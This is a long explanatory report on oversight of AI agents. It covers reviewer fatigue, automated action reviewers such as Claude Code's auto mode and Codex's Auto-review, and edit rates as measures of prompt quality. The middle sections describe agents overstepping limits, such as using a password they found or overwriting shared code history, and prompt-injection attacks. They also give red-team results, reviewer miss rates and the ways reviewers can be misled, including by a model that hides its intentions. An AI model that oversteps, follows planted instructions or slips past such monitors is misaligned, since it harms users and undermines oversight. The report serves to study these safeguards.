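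A program simulated all the reviewers in these tests. For one test, Zhang and colleagues based the reviewers' decline in accuracy on a study of mammogram reading, in which the rate of correct recalls fell from 78% to 66% over 100 films. The simulated reviewers made mistakes at random, so they were no more likely to err on hard images than on easy ones.

Mou and colleagues dropped the assumption about the shape of the curve. Their system tracks the person's recent right and wrong answers and adjusts how much it hands over to them. In tests with three simulated reviewers based on real people who had labelled images, the system was 0.9 to 3.3 percentage points more accurate than a version that ignored time. When they replayed 200 actual answers from each of the three people, the gains were 3.8, 1.8 and 0.8 points, although the last was too small to distinguish from chance.

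Most of the benefit came from learning each person's usual pattern in advance. Withholding all feedback during the session lowered performance by at most 0.36 points. That would suit the retailer, which often won't know for weeks whether an approval was right. A company could start by capping the length of review sessions and spreading the riskiest items across the hours when its staff tend to do well. Mou and colleagues also note that a system that relies on feedback gets no evidence of recovery if it stops sending cases to a tired reviewer, so it should keep sending a few.

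### Turan's 125 actions

Turan's study from June 2026 applies these ideas to AI agents that run commands and edit code. Turan, an independent researcher, wrote out 125 actions and labelled 42 as safe, 52 as needing approval and 31 as fit to be blocked. Turan deliberately made most of them hard cases. They include 54 ambiguous actions, such as installing a software package, 23 disguised or hostile ones, such as an encoded command to delete files, and 16 that look alarming, 12 of which are harmless.

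A guard, made up of fixed rules and a language model, gave each action a risk score. Actions below the cutoff ran and the rest went to a person. Turan set the cost of each outcome as follows:

| Correct label | Cost if the action runs | Cost if it goes to a person |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Safe | 0 | 1 |
| Needs approval | 5 | 0 |
| Should be blocked | 50 | 1 |

With these costs, the cheapest policy was to send almost everything to a person. The guard had to flag practically every safe action to catch every dangerous one. A stronger language model helped only slightly, making it safe to let a small number of actions run without review.

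Much of this result follows from the table. If an action is either safe or fit to be blocked, sending it to a person carries a penalty of 1 either way, while letting it run carries an expected penalty of 50 times the chance that it should be blocked. Sending it is better once that chance passes 2%. In a set where a quarter of the actions should be blocked and two-thirds are dangerous in some way, few will have a chance below 2%. Turan acknowledges that the 50-to-1 ratio was a choice and that a smaller one would give a different answer. The finding does not transfer to the retailer, where 0.2% of actions are harmful.

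Turan also questions whether "dangerous" has a settled meaning. Three reviewers, all language models playing a role (cautious, pragmatic or strict about compliance), labelled the same 125 actions. Their agreement was 0.52 on Fleiss' kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement. The pragmatic reviewer called 87 actions safe and the cautious one only 45. The majority view matched Turan's own label 74% of the time. Instructions about risk tolerance can therefore change a model's labels a good deal, but this is only weak evidence of how far human reviewers would differ.

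If people do differ that much, p in the review formula depends partly on whose standard the company adopts. Turan limits the argument to matters of judgement where outcomes come late, and excludes fields such as bank fraud, where a company eventually learns the truth and can measure people and models against it. The retailer has both kinds of case. A refund to the wrong account is wrong by anyone's standard, but two sensible supervisors could disagree about a goodwill credit.

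The study's best-known claim is that more review can make a system less safe. Turan simulated a reviewer who catches every dangerous action up to a set number of reviews, which the study calls capacity. After that, the catch rate drops by two percentage points with each additional review until it reaches 20%. Turan then varied the guard's cutoff and counted the dangerous actions that either the guard let run or the reviewer approved.

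| Reviewer's capacity | Safest share to send | Dangerous actions let through at that share | Dangerous actions let through if everything is sent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 reviews | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 reviews | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 reviews | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Sending everything was worse in all three cases. A reviewer with a capacity of 25 let through 42% of the dangerous actions when sent 80 of the 125 actions, and 57% when sent all 125. Turan wrote the actions and a working guard scored them, but the reviewer was simulated, and the fatigue curve was not based on data from people. Turan says the result follows from assuming a reviewer who tires in this way, and proposes a study with people to find the actual curve. The percentages are therefore weak evidence of how real reviewers would perform.

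The result also depends on the order of the queue. In Turan's model, a routine item does harm only when it comes before a dangerous one and leaves the reviewer with less attention for it. If the reviewer took the highest-risk items first, the extra routine ones would come last and could not affect decisions already made. Sending everything would then waste the reviewer's time but be no less safe. A live queue can't sort requests that haven't arrived, but it can put the riskiest waiting item first. The retailer could do this now with the scores it already has, before it decides how many of the 517 flagged items its staff should see.

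## The case for an automated reviewer with people as the fallback

Even with good flags, the retailer's staff would approve about 28 of every 29 actions in their queue. Some designers would leave those decisions to a second model and call a person only when that model keeps blocking the agent's actions. The best-documented examples are in coding agents. Anthropic added an automated reviewer called auto mode to its coding agent, Claude Code, in March 2026, and OpenAI released one called Auto-review for its agent, Codex, in April.

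Both companies were reacting to how people use approval gates. Claude Code users approved 93% of requests, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and over time stopped paying close attention to them. Others avoided the requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that a quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks switched off. By June, nearly half of active command-line users had written rules approving some commands in advance, many of which were broad enough to let almost anything run. OpenAI's *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) found that a sizable minority of users let Codex run any command beginning with "python", which can start a program that does almost anything. Without an automated reviewer, these users' agents would run with little or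 no review.

### Why the reviewer is separate

Trębacz and colleagues argue against letting a coding agent judge its own actions because developers optimise the agent to complete the user's task, which creates pressure to treat an approval gate as one more obstacle. The reviewer only has to decide whether one proposed action should run. Keeping that decision in a separate model call also lets a company test and revise its approval policy without changing the agent.

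The agent and its reviewer may still have a lot in common. Auto-review's reviewer is itself a Codex agent, and auto mode's reviewer is a Claude model. If the agent and reviewer misread a request in the same way, the reviewer will approve the agent's mistake.

Anthropic lists four reasons why an agent might propose a dangerous action. It may be overeager and, in trying to help, go further than the user would approve, for instance by using a password it found. It may misjudge how much an action will affect, for instance by mistaking a shared database for a test copy. It may be following hostile instructions planted in a file or web page, an attack known as prompt injection. Or it may be pursuing a goal of its own, which Anthropic said in March it did not see in practice. Anthropic tuned its reviewer mainly for the first two, using examples from internal testing.

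### What the reviewer reads

The reviewer in auto mode is a classifier, a model that sorts actions into allowed and blocked. In the March design, it received only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Software removed the agent's explanations and all tool outputs.

Anthropic withheld the explanations because they could lead the classifier to a bad decision, for example if the agent wrote that the user had implicitly approved a deletion. It withheld tool results because hostile text usually arrives through them. If a web page contains a planted instruction to send the user's passwords to an outside address, the classifier never receives the page. It does receive the agent's attempt to send the passwords, and the user did not ask for that in any message.

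Anthropic also tried putting the agent's messages and the tool results back into the classifier's input, but the classifier then did worse on real overeager actions. When Anthropic gave it only the tool calls, without the user's messages, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things that users had plainly requested.

However, the classifier can't check where a detail came from. If an agent cancels a computing job that the user never named, the classifier can't determine whether the agent looked up the job's number or invented it. This would be a serious gap for the retailer, because a reviewer that never receives the order record can't detect that a refund is going to the wrong account.

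OpenAI gives its reviewer a fuller view. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the reviewer receives a compact transcript that includes the agent's visible updates and relevant tool outputs and leaves out only its hidden reasoning. The reviewer can also look things up, though it rarely does. Such a reviewer could compare the job number with the result of the lookup, but it also reads text that the agent or an attacker wrote.

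Anthropic has since given its classifier more information, most of it supplied by software. The classifier also receives the project's file of standing instructions, according to Anthropic's current manual, *Choose a permission mode*. Before a command that could discard unsaved changes, Claude Code checks whether there are any and gives the classifier the result. Similarly, the retailer's own software could attach the order record to each refund, which would give the reviewer the facts without the agent's account of them.

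### Auto mode step by step

Suppose a programmer asks Claude Code to tidy up a project. Each action the agent proposes goes through the same series of steps, which ends as soon as one step allows or blocks the action.

1. Fixed rules come first. They allow tools that cannot change anything, such as reading and searching files. The programmer's own rules apply as well, except that auto mode suspends any broad enough to permit arbitrary code, because they would let the riskiest commands skip the classifier. A narrow rule, such as one allowing a single test command, stays in force.
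2. Edits to files inside the project run without a classifier check. Anthropic's reasoning is that version control, which keeps earlier versions of files, lets the programmer inspect these edits later. This is after-the-fact review, and it spares routine work any delay. The current version makes an exception for some sensitive files, including the agent's own settings.
3. Everything else goes to a fast filter, including shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project. The filter answers yes or no to blocking, without any reasoning, and its instructions tell it to err on the side of blocking. If the answer is no, the action runs.
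4. If the filter flags the action, the classifier considers the same material again with an instruction to reason carefully. Only this slower check can block the action. Since just the final instruction differs, the system can reuse most of the computation from the first pass.

The classifier's policy has more than twenty block rules, which cover destroying data or sending it outside, weakening security, trusting unknown code or services, and bypassing review or affecting other people's work. The classifier then considers a short list of exceptions, and finally whether the user authorised the action. Anything the agent chose by itself counts as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. For example, "Clean up my branches" does not authorise deleting a whole batch of them, and "can we fix this?" counts as a question rather than an instruction.

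A separate program also scans what tools return and, if the text looks like an attack, adds a warning before the agent reads it. When an agent hands part of its work to a helper agent, the classifier checks the task before the helper starts and checks the helper's actions when it returns its results. Without the check on the task, the helper would treat the agent's instructions as the user's, and an unauthorised task would look authorised.

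The free steps would save the retailer less than they save a programmer, because all of its daily actions would go to the fast filter.

### After a block

When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the refusal as the result of its tool call, with an instruction to find a safer way and not to work around the block. Anthropic reports that the agent usually finds another way, so it typically has to retry only once after a false alarm.

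After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, auto mode pauses and Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. Auto mode resumes once the user approves the action. Users can also open a list of recently blocked actions and allow the agent to retry one. If a fault prevents the classifier from returning a verdict, Claude Code blocks the action.

This fallback works only if a person is present. In the March design, an unattended run ended when it reached either limit. According to the current manual, the agent instead skips the blocked action and continues working.

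Codex has a similar limit. It interrupts the agent's turn after three denials in a row, or ten in the last fifty reviews. The user can approve one retry of a denied action, but the reviewer checks the request again with the user's approval attached and can still refuse it.

Both limits count blocks, so they bring in a person when the reviewer blocks too many actions. They don't catch actions the reviewer wrongly approves.

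Isolated false alarms would rarely trigger the fallback. At Anthropic's reported false-alarm rate of 0.4%, an agent would take an average of 5,000 harmless actions to collect twenty blocks. Repeated blocks are more likely to share a cause. According to the manual, the classifier usually lacks information about the company's systems, such as which storage belongs to the company. An agent that keeps trying to do something the user would refuse would also reach the limit, which Anthropic designed for this case.

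### Anthropic's results

Anthropic tested auto mode on three sets of actions. The first was 10,000 real tool calls by its employees' agents, which it used to measure false alarms. The second was 52 real overeager actions that an employee had refused or someone had flagged afterwards. The third was 1,000 synthetic attempts to send sensitive data outside, many of them disguised. The miss rate is the share of dangerous actions that the classifier let through.

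| Measure | Fast filter alone | Both checks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| False alarms on 10,000 real calls | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Misses on 52 real overeager actions | 6.6% | 17% |
| Misses on 1,000 synthetic data leaks | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The slower check removes about 810 false alarms in every 10,000 calls, but it also clears some dangerous actions that the filter had correctly flagged. The 17% miss rate on overeager actions is uncertain because it is based on only about nine misses in 52 actions. A standard 95% confidence interval for that rate is about 9% to 30%.

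In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had authorised. In one case, a user said "clean up the PR", meaning a proposed set of code changes, and the classifier treated this as permission to overwrite the project's shared history. In other cases, it treated approval of one action as approval of a later, similar one. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions, but none of the changes did more good than harm.

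The current manual sets a stricter standard for consent. A user's message can clear a block only if it names both the action and the detail that makes it dangerous, such as which branch to overwrite. "You can force-push" is not enough because it names only the action. The classifier also enforces limits stated in conversation, such as "don't push", but it rereads them from the transcript each time, so a limit can disappear when the software shortens a long conversation. Anthropic recommends a fixed rule for anything that must never happen.

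If the retailer's reviewer performed as well on refunds as Anthropic's did on code, which is a generous assumption, the two checks together would stop about 17 of the day's 20 harmful actions and wrongly block about 40 harmless ones. At $20 each, those wrong blocks would cost $800 a day. The fast filter alone would flag 867 actions, far more than the 500 that staff can review. Even a larger team with an 80% catch rate would stop only about 15 of the 20 harmful actions.

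Staff could recheck the 57 or so blocked actions and release the harmless ones for about $114 a day. But with the same 80% catch rate, they would also release about three of the 17 harmful actions, at a cost of $1,000 each. Those mistakes would cost more than correcting the false alarms would save.

### Auto-review and the sandbox

Codex relies more on a sandbox, a restricted area where the agent can work freely but cannot reach other files or the internet without permission. Auto-review is used only when the agent asks to go outside the sandbox, for example to download something or edit a file elsewhere on the computer. It answers the request in place of a person and does not give the agent any new permissions.

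Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the effect with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and the reviewer judged the other 720. It approved 713 and denied seven. After four of the denials the agent found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped and asked the user. Manual approval would have interrupted the user 720 times. The proportions vary with the task and with how restrictive a company makes its sandbox.

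The sandbox therefore handled 93% of the actions before any model reviewed them. OpenAI advises companies with too many routine reviews to adjust the sandbox's boundary first, for instance by letting the agent write to one extra folder, rather than train the reviewer to approve routine requests.

These counts measure convenience better than safety. They do not include how many of the seven denied actions or the 713 approved ones were harmful. OpenAI also reports that the reviewer approved 99.1% of a sample of requests that users had approved. If some of those users approved requests without reading them, the reviewer's agreement with them is no evidence that the actions were safe.

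OpenAI tested the reviewer's safety on cases that were at least partly synthetic, because its internal traffic contains few dangerous actions. The reviewer denied 90.3% of synthetic overeager actions and 99.3% of synthetic prompt injections in three categories: running an attacker's code, stealing secrets and uploading data. The denial rate for prompt injections falls to 90.2% when destructive deletions and data tampering are included. Trębacz and colleagues say that the reviewer allowed most of those extra cases because they were not serious enough, and that OpenAI's researchers often agreed.

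The difference between OpenAI's 90.3% and the 83% that Anthropic's classifier caught does not show which reviewer is better, because OpenAI's figure comes from invented cases and Anthropic's from real ones. Anthropic's classifier caught 94.3% of invented data leaks.

### How the defaults changed

Auto mode launched in March only on Team plans, and only with an administrator's approval (Help Net Security, *Anthropic trims action approval loop, lets Claude Code make the call*, 2026). It reached individual subscribers on the Pro plan in May (Anthropic, *Week 21 · May 18–22, 2026*, 2026). On 14 August, Anthropic made it the default for new Claude Code sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans. In late October, the company announced that it would also become the default in most of its other Claude apps on those plans.

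Anthropic justified the August change with several new tests. In one, a study of 1,053 paid testers, auto mode blocked far more dangerous commands than people did. Anthropic also had a model grade the harm in real sessions from May and June that its safety systems had flagged. Among manually approved sessions, 6.3% contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of auto mode sessions. Users had chosen their own mode, though, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work.

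Since version 2.1.283, interactive sessions in the terminal and the VS Code editor have started in auto mode on every plan. Soldani (2026), in *Claude Code Complete User Handbook*, checked a later version, 2.1.322, on 12 November. Organisations can switch auto mode off. Manual approval remains the default for organisations using the settings for US health-privacy law and for automated runs with no mode set.

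OpenAI has been slower to change its default, although by the end of April Auto-review sessions already accounted for most of the text processed in the company's internal use of the Codex desktop app. The Codex documentation lists the user as the default reviewer and Auto-review as a setting. An August release added a quicker way to turn it on (Vaughan, 2026, *Codex CLI v0.147.0*). Releasebot's *Codex Updates & Release Notes* (2026) mentions no change of default in its updates from 27 October to 18 November.

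### Testing by vendors and outsiders

Most of this evidence comes from companies testing products they sell. Outsiders cannot easily repeat Anthropic's tests because the company has not released the classifier separately. *Ajar* (2026), a comparison of defences for agents, had to test auto mode inside Claude Code and could score it only on actions the agent proposed, so auto mode had fewer test cases than the other defences. OpenAI, by contrast, publishes Auto-review's code and policy.

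Anthropic brought in two outside testers. One of them, Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, attacked auto mode with synthetic cases, helped Anthropic strengthen it, and tested it again. The miss rate fell from 12% to 7% on a mix of attacks Anthropic had studied and attacks it had never received. Among the attacks it had never received, the revised classifier caught about half of those the earlier version had missed, but missed about 2% of those the earlier version had caught.

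Trajectory Labs ran 72 prompt-injection scenarios ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review. Most of this gap came from the agents rather than the reviewers, since with no reviewer the success rate averaged 0.09% against the Claude models and was 19.03% against the OpenAI model. Auto-review prevented more than two-thirds of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. OpenAI had released a newer version by the time Anthropic published the results.

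Tests outside such commissioned work can produce very different results. In *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary*, Crosley describes an August test by Rehberger in which attacks on auto mode succeeded 60% to 80% of the time, though some samples had as few as five runs.

The most detailed independent study is *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026). It tested auto mode in April on requests with a clear purpose but a vague scope, such as "cancel my stale job for ticket 4812" in a system that also held similarly named jobs. The 128 requests combined four kinds of maintenance task with four levels of precision, four levels of breadth and two levels of risk. A fixed rule used the ticket number, owner and environment to determine which items each request authorised the agent to touch.

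While carrying out these requests, the agent attempted 253 actions that would change something. Auto mode let through 115 of the 142 unsafe ones, a miss rate of 81.0%, and blocked 22 of the 111 safe ones, a false-alarm rate of 19.8%. On the 160 actions the classifier itself evaluated, it missed 70.3% of the unsafe ones and wrongly blocked 31.9% of the safe ones. Miss rates ranged from 53% for cancelling jobs to 93% for deleting stored files. When the stakes were higher, auto mode's miss rate fell from 88.1% to 74.7%, but its false-alarm rate rose from 9.2% to 34.8%.

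Ji and colleagues say their 81.0% miss rate does not contradict Anthropic's 17%. Anthropic used cases from ordinary work in which an agent had gone too far. Ji and colleagues built a stress test that put permitted and forbidden items side by side, and more than half of the agent's actions in it were unsafe. They used one agent model, simulated tools and a single run of each request. A language model judged the actions, and it agreed with a human checker on 44 of 50. Anthropic has since changed the classifier, so the current miss rate on these requests may differ.

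Even so, the result is hard to dismiss as the product of an artificial puzzle. People often give agents vague instructions, and Anthropic had already identified misread consent as the classifier's main weakness. In its March account, Anthropic says auto mode should, for example, block an agent that guesses which job to cancel when the request is vague. The retailer would face the same difficulty with a customer who writes "please sort out my last order", which could mean a refund, a replacement or a cancellation.

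Using an automated reviewer also does not address the accountability argument. If data protection law required a retailer to have meaningful human involvement, adding a second model would not meet that requirement.

### Where the companies still want a person

Anthropic called auto mode a substantial improvement for people who had switched the checks off, but "arguably a regression" for anyone who reviews every action carefully. When Anthropic made auto mode the default in August, it still advised users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. According to the current manual, auto mode "does not guarantee safety" and should not replace review of sensitive operations.

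OpenAI gives similar warnings. Its testers in some cases misled Auto-review into approving commands, and Trębacz and colleagues do not expect such reviewers ever to offer firm guarantees. They also do not present Auto-review as protection against a model that deliberately hides its intentions. Such a model could write a request that looks harmless, or act inside the sandbox, where the reviewer never checks. They recommend other safeguards for that risk, including monitoring the model's reasoning.

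Both products let a company keep people in charge of particular actions. A programmer using auto mode can write a rule that always sends a certain command, such as publishing code, to a person. According to Releasebot, the Codex documentation covers command rules that require fresh human approval. The retailer could use rules like these to send every refund above $200 to a supervisor and leave the rest to the automated reviewer.

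## The case for using edit rates to find weak prompts

An automated reviewer can block a bad refund, but the prompt behind it may produce another the next day. To prevent that, the retailer has to work out which of its 40 prompts is at fault. Harmful actions are too rare to show this quickly, but staff edits are much more common. Supporters of tracking edits see them as the easiest evidence of quality for a company to collect, because staff already make them as part of their work.

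### A by-product of ordinary work

A support worker who changes a draft wants to send a better reply, and recording the change takes no extra effort. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2026) contrasts such edits with the usual feedback for training models, which companies get by paying people to compare pairs of answers. Misra and colleagues assume that users' edits are of reasonable quality because users need the result themselves, and they use the size of an edit to measure how deficient the draft was. *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits* (Gao, Taymanov and colleagues, 2024) uses the same measure but notes that people also edit to suit their own taste.

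Edits come from reviews the retailer has already paid for, while similar evidence would be expensive to buy. Scoring 150 outputs from each prompt would take 6,000 reviews, which would cost $12,000 at the usual $2 each and occupy the whole team for 12 days.

web.dev's *Evaluation-driven development*, a guide for people who build websites, recommends storing every prompt version as programmers store code. It also advises collecting users' rewrites and abandoned outputs, and turning recurring problems into test cases.

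### Post-editing in machine translation

The idea comes from machine translation, where researchers in the 1990s were already counting the keystrokes needed to correct a translation. Asking people to rate each translation instead was slow and gave inconsistent results. In *A Study of Translation Edit Rate with Targeted Human Annotation* (2006), Snover, Dorr and colleagues turned the amount of correction a translation needed into a standard score.

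Their translation edit rate (TER) is the number of edits needed to turn the machine's sentence into a reference translation, divided by the number of words in the reference. Inserting, deleting or replacing a word counts as one edit, as does moving a run of words of any length. In one example, the machine wrote "the Saudis" where the reference had "Saudi Arabia", put "this week" in a different place and left out "American" before "New York Times". Correcting this takes two replacements, one move and one insertion. The reference has 13 words, so these four edits give a TER of 31%, although the translation is fluent and means nearly the same thing.

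The human-targeted version, HTER, avoids most of these false penalties. A person edits the machine's sentence until it is fluent and has the right meaning, and the score counts only the edits needed to reach that version. On 100 Arabic sentences translated by two systems, the average score fell from 49.6% with four ready-made references to 33.5% with HTER. HTER also correlated better with people's ratings than TER did (0.63 compared with 0.54, where 1 is a perfect match). It correlated better with each of two human judges than the judges did with each other (0.48).

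However, Snover and colleagues obtained these scores under controlled conditions. Their editors spent three to seven minutes on each sentence, were coached to change as little as possible, and had their work checked by other people. Snover and colleagues warn that without that coaching, editors would take shortcuts such as copying a reference translation, and the scores would be much higher. A support worker has no reason to make the smallest possible change, and may retype a sound paragraph because that is quicker than checking it. The translation study is therefore good evidence for HTER but weaker evidence for edit rates collected at work.

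### Four measures on one reply

Suppose the agent drafts "We have sent your refund." The worker knows that the payment goes out tomorrow and changes the reply to "We will send your refund."

| Measure | Result for this reply | What it misses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Edit distance | 5 characters | Importance: changing "happy to help" to "glad to help" also takes 5 |
| Distance divided by length | 5 of 25 characters, or 20% | Short corrections in long texts: the same change in a 250-character reply scores 2% |
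| Edit rate, counting changes above 10% | One edited output | Severity: a 12% change and a 90% change count the same |
| Share discarded | No discarded output, because the worker kept the draft | The reason: the draft may have been bad, or the customer may have cancelled |

With a cutoff of 50% instead of 10%, the edit rate would count only heavily edited replies and leave this one out. The log needs a separate entry for the share discarded, because comparing the two texts would still give a distance of five if the worker had deleted the draft and typed the new sentence from scratch.

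Edit distance can also misjudge effort when people move or paste text. Devatine and Abraham (2024), in *Assessing Human Editing Effort on LLM-Generated Texts via Compression-Based Edit Distance*, timed four people with accounting experience as each corrected 200 AI-written answers. They proposed a measure based on data compression, which counts the new phrases needed to describe the edited text given the original, so a moved paragraph adds little. This measure had a correlation of 0.71 with editing time, compared with 0.68 for edit distance and 0.42 for TER. Editors could also paste from reference material, and when the researchers added that material to the original text, the correlation rose to 0.81 for the compression measure and fell to 0.59 for edit distance. The two measures did about equally well on a set of translations corrected with a tool that did not support moving blocks of text.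 A company whose staff often paste from policy pages would gain most from the compression measure.

Dividing the amount of editing by the length of the text can change the conclusion. At NYU Langone Health, Small, Austrian and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model*, had ten junior doctors improve summaries of 100 hospital stays. Each stay had one summary by an AI system and one by a physician, and the editors did not know which was which. They changed an average of 617 characters in the AI summaries and 782 in the physicians', a difference that could be due to chance. As a share of the longer version's length, the averages were 31.5% and 44.8%, a clear difference. An edit share of 31.5% might suggest a weak prompt to someone who did not know that the physicians' own summaries needed more editing.

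Small and colleagues also used a language model to measure how much editing changed the meaning of the AI summaries, and found a change of only 2.4%. Such scores tend to be low for any two texts about the same patient, so the doctors may still have corrected important facts.

A single edit distance also mixes additions with deletions. Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?*, compared clinicians' replies to 300 patient messages with drafts from three small AI models without special adaptation. On average, the drafts contained 26% of what the clinicians wrote, but only 7% of the drafts' content matched anything in the clinicians' replies. For broad themes, such as empathy or questions about symptoms, the figures were 74% and 49%. The drafts covered many of the right topics but got the specifics wrong and included too much. However, the clinicians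 wrote their replies independently and might have kept more of a draft if they had started from one.

In *AI-Assisted Scientific Assessment* (2026), a case study on climate change, experts kept most of the AI's sentences in some form, but the final report was longer and most of its sentences were new. The edit distance would be large even though the experts found most of the draft usable.

Text that appears in every output makes drafts look better than they are. *Structure for Reading, Prose for Writing* (2026) compares an AI system's answers on a form with the version a professional submitted. The submitted document shared 26% of its ten-word sequences with the blank form. The retailer should likewise remove its standard greeting and signature before comparing replies.

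The edit rate is of little use if people change almost everything. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026) found 35 studies of AI-drafted replies to patients. In real-world pilots, clinicians used few of the drafts and edited nearly all of those they used. In that situation, a company can learn more from the size of the edits and the share of drafts discarded than from the edit rate.

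### Refusals as corrections to actions

When an agent proposes an action instead of text, a supervisor's refusal or change can count as the edit. *Adoption Telemetry* (2026) defines the override rate as the share of an AI system's recommendations that a team reverses. If supervisors refuse or change 30 of the 300 refunds an agent proposes under one prompt, that prompt's override rate is 10%. The paper warns that calculating this rate requires matching a person's later action to the agent's earlier output, and that production systems often do not record the link. For example, if the agent refunds $45 and a supervisor adds $15 the next morning, the log may show two unrelated payments.

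Logs that do record decisions need careful counting. According to Anthropic's manual on monitoring Claude Code, the tool logs each decision to accept or reject a tool call, along with its source, such as a standing rule or the user. A rejected call produces no result, so counting only results gives a refusal rate of zero. Automatic approvals can also lower the apparent refusal rate. If rules approve 900 calls, and users approve 100 and refuse 20, the refusal rate is 2% of all calls but 17% of those users decided. The log's "prompt" identifier refers to a single user request, so a company that wants to compare prompt versions has to add its own label.

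Hospitals have long experience with override rates, because their record systems interrupt staff with warnings that staff can dismiss. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* (Al Wahsh, Juskewitch and colleagues, 2025) examined about 1,500 kinds of alert at the Mayo Clinic over six months. Nearly half of all overrides came from 11 of them, few enough for a panel of experts to review in a single meeting. The override rate was a good guide to which alerts to examine, but the panel could not use it to decide which ones to remove, because some alerts with rates of 86% or more were reminders that regulations required.

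Staff can have good reasons for an override, such as a duplicate message or a known exception, and *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* advises managers not to rely on a single override rate. Similarly, the retailer's supervisors might refuse a refund because a colleague has already paid it. Supervisors also refuse some actions by mistake. If they catch 80% of the harmful actions among the 517 flagged each day and wrongly refuse 2% of the harmless ones, about 10 of their 24 daily refusals will be errors.

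### Correcting for what reviewers see

A company can learn whether a person would change an output only by having someone review it. *Edit Discovery in Human–AI Interactions* (Mirrokni, Kiyani and colleagues, 2026) studies how to choose outputs for review to find as many needed edits as possible. It shows that the best policy sends an output to an editor when the probability of an edit exceeds a threshold, which is higher for outputs that cost more to check. This policy is good for collecting corrections, but it would make a prompt's edit rate look too high because it selects outputs that are more likely to need editing.

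Suppose a prompt produces 1,000 outputs and the retailer flags 100. Reviewers check all 100 and edit 40. They also check a random 90 of the other 900 and edit nine. Combining the two groups gives 49 edits in 190 outputs, or 26%. But the 10% edit rate in the random sample implies that about 90 of the 900 unflagged outputs need edits, so the true total is about 130 in 1,000, or 13%. Jarmak recommends this kind of weighting whenever a sample over-represents some cases.

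Without the random sample, a change in which actions are flagged could be mistaken for a change in how well the agent performs. If the retailer tightened its cutoff for flagging, fewer harmless actions would reach the queue and the refusal rate would rise, even though the agent was no worse.

### Flagging one prompt

Suppose staff edit 20% of outputs on average. They edit 60 of prompt A's 200 outputs, or 30%, and 7 of prompt B's 20, or 35%. B has the higher rate, but there is much less evidence for it.

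The standard error measures how far chance typically moves an observed rate from the true one. For a true rate p and n outputs, it is √(p(1 − p)/n). If p is 20%, the standard error is 2.8 percentage points for A and 8.9 for B. A's rate is 10 points above average, or about 3.5 standard errors, and B's is 15 points above, or about 1.7. Statisticians call the number of standard errors z. A prompt with a true rate of 20% would do as badly as A about once in 2,000 tries, and as badly as B about once in 12.

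The retailer can also correct the rates themselves, using a method called shrinkage. It adds a fixed number of imaginary outputs to each prompt, edited at the average rate. With 50 imaginary outputs, ten of them edited, the results are:

- A: (60 + 10)/(200 + 50) = 28%
- B: (7 + 10)/(20 + 50) = 24%

The order reverses. A's rate barely moves because it has 200 real outputs behind it, while most of B's distance from the average disappears.

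The number of imaginary outputs should depend on how much the prompts' true edit rates differ. Fifty is right if the spread of those rates, measured by their standard deviation, is about 5.6 percentage points. The retailer can estimate this spread from its own records. If each prompt has 100 outputs, chance alone produces a spread of about 4 points. If the observed spread is 6.9 points, the true spread is about √(6.9² − 4²), or 5.6. If the true spread is smaller than 5.6 points, the retailer should add more imaginary outputs.

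Prompts with the same z can cause very different amounts of work. A prompt with 20,000 outputs and an edit rate of 21% has the same z as A. Its rate is one percentage point above average, but it produces 200 extra edits, compared with 20 for A. The retailer could use z to decide whether a problem is real and the number of extra edits to decide what to fix first.

These formulas assume that outputs are independent, which would not hold if, for example, one worker who rewrites everything had handled most of A's.

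### Testing 40 prompts at once

A common rule flags any result that chance would produce less than 5% of the time. If the retailer applies it to 40 equally good prompts, it will raise about two false flags per round (40 × 0.05), with an 87% chance of at least one. Someone could therefore spend every week fixing prompts that have nothing wrong with them.

The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of tests. Each prompt must then pass a cutoff of 0.125%, or about three standard errors. A still qualifies, but B does not. The Šidák correction, which Small and colleagues applied to their 11 secondary comparisons, would give almost the same cutoff, 0.128%.

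Both corrections are designed to avoid even one false flag, which may be too strict if checking a prompt takes only an hour. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure instead limits the expected share of flags that are false. It ranks the prompts from the least likely result to the most likely, then compares the first probability with a threshold of 0.125%, the second with 0.25%, the third with 0.375% and so on. It flags every prompt down to the last one whose probability is at or below its threshold.

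Strict cutoffs require more data. To find how many outputs it takes to notice a rise from 20% to 30%, set the 10-point rise equal to three standard errors and solve for n:

n = 3² × 0.2 × 0.8/0.1² = 144

With 144 outputs, a prompt with a true edit rate of 30% has only about an even chance of being flagged, because its measured rate is as likely to fall below 30% as above it. Raising that chance to 90% takes about 320 outputs. If the retailer spreads its 500 daily reviews evenly, each prompt gets 12 or 13 a day, so reviewing 144 outputs takes about 12 days and reviewing 320 takes about 26.

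Harm counts would take far longer than edit rates to reveal a change. On the same terms, it takes 36 outputs to detect that an edit rate has doubled from 20% to 40%, but about 4,500 correctly labelled outputs to detect that a harm rate has doubled from 0.2% to 0.4%. This is the best statistical argument for edit rates, as long as people edit more when quality falls.

### Control charts

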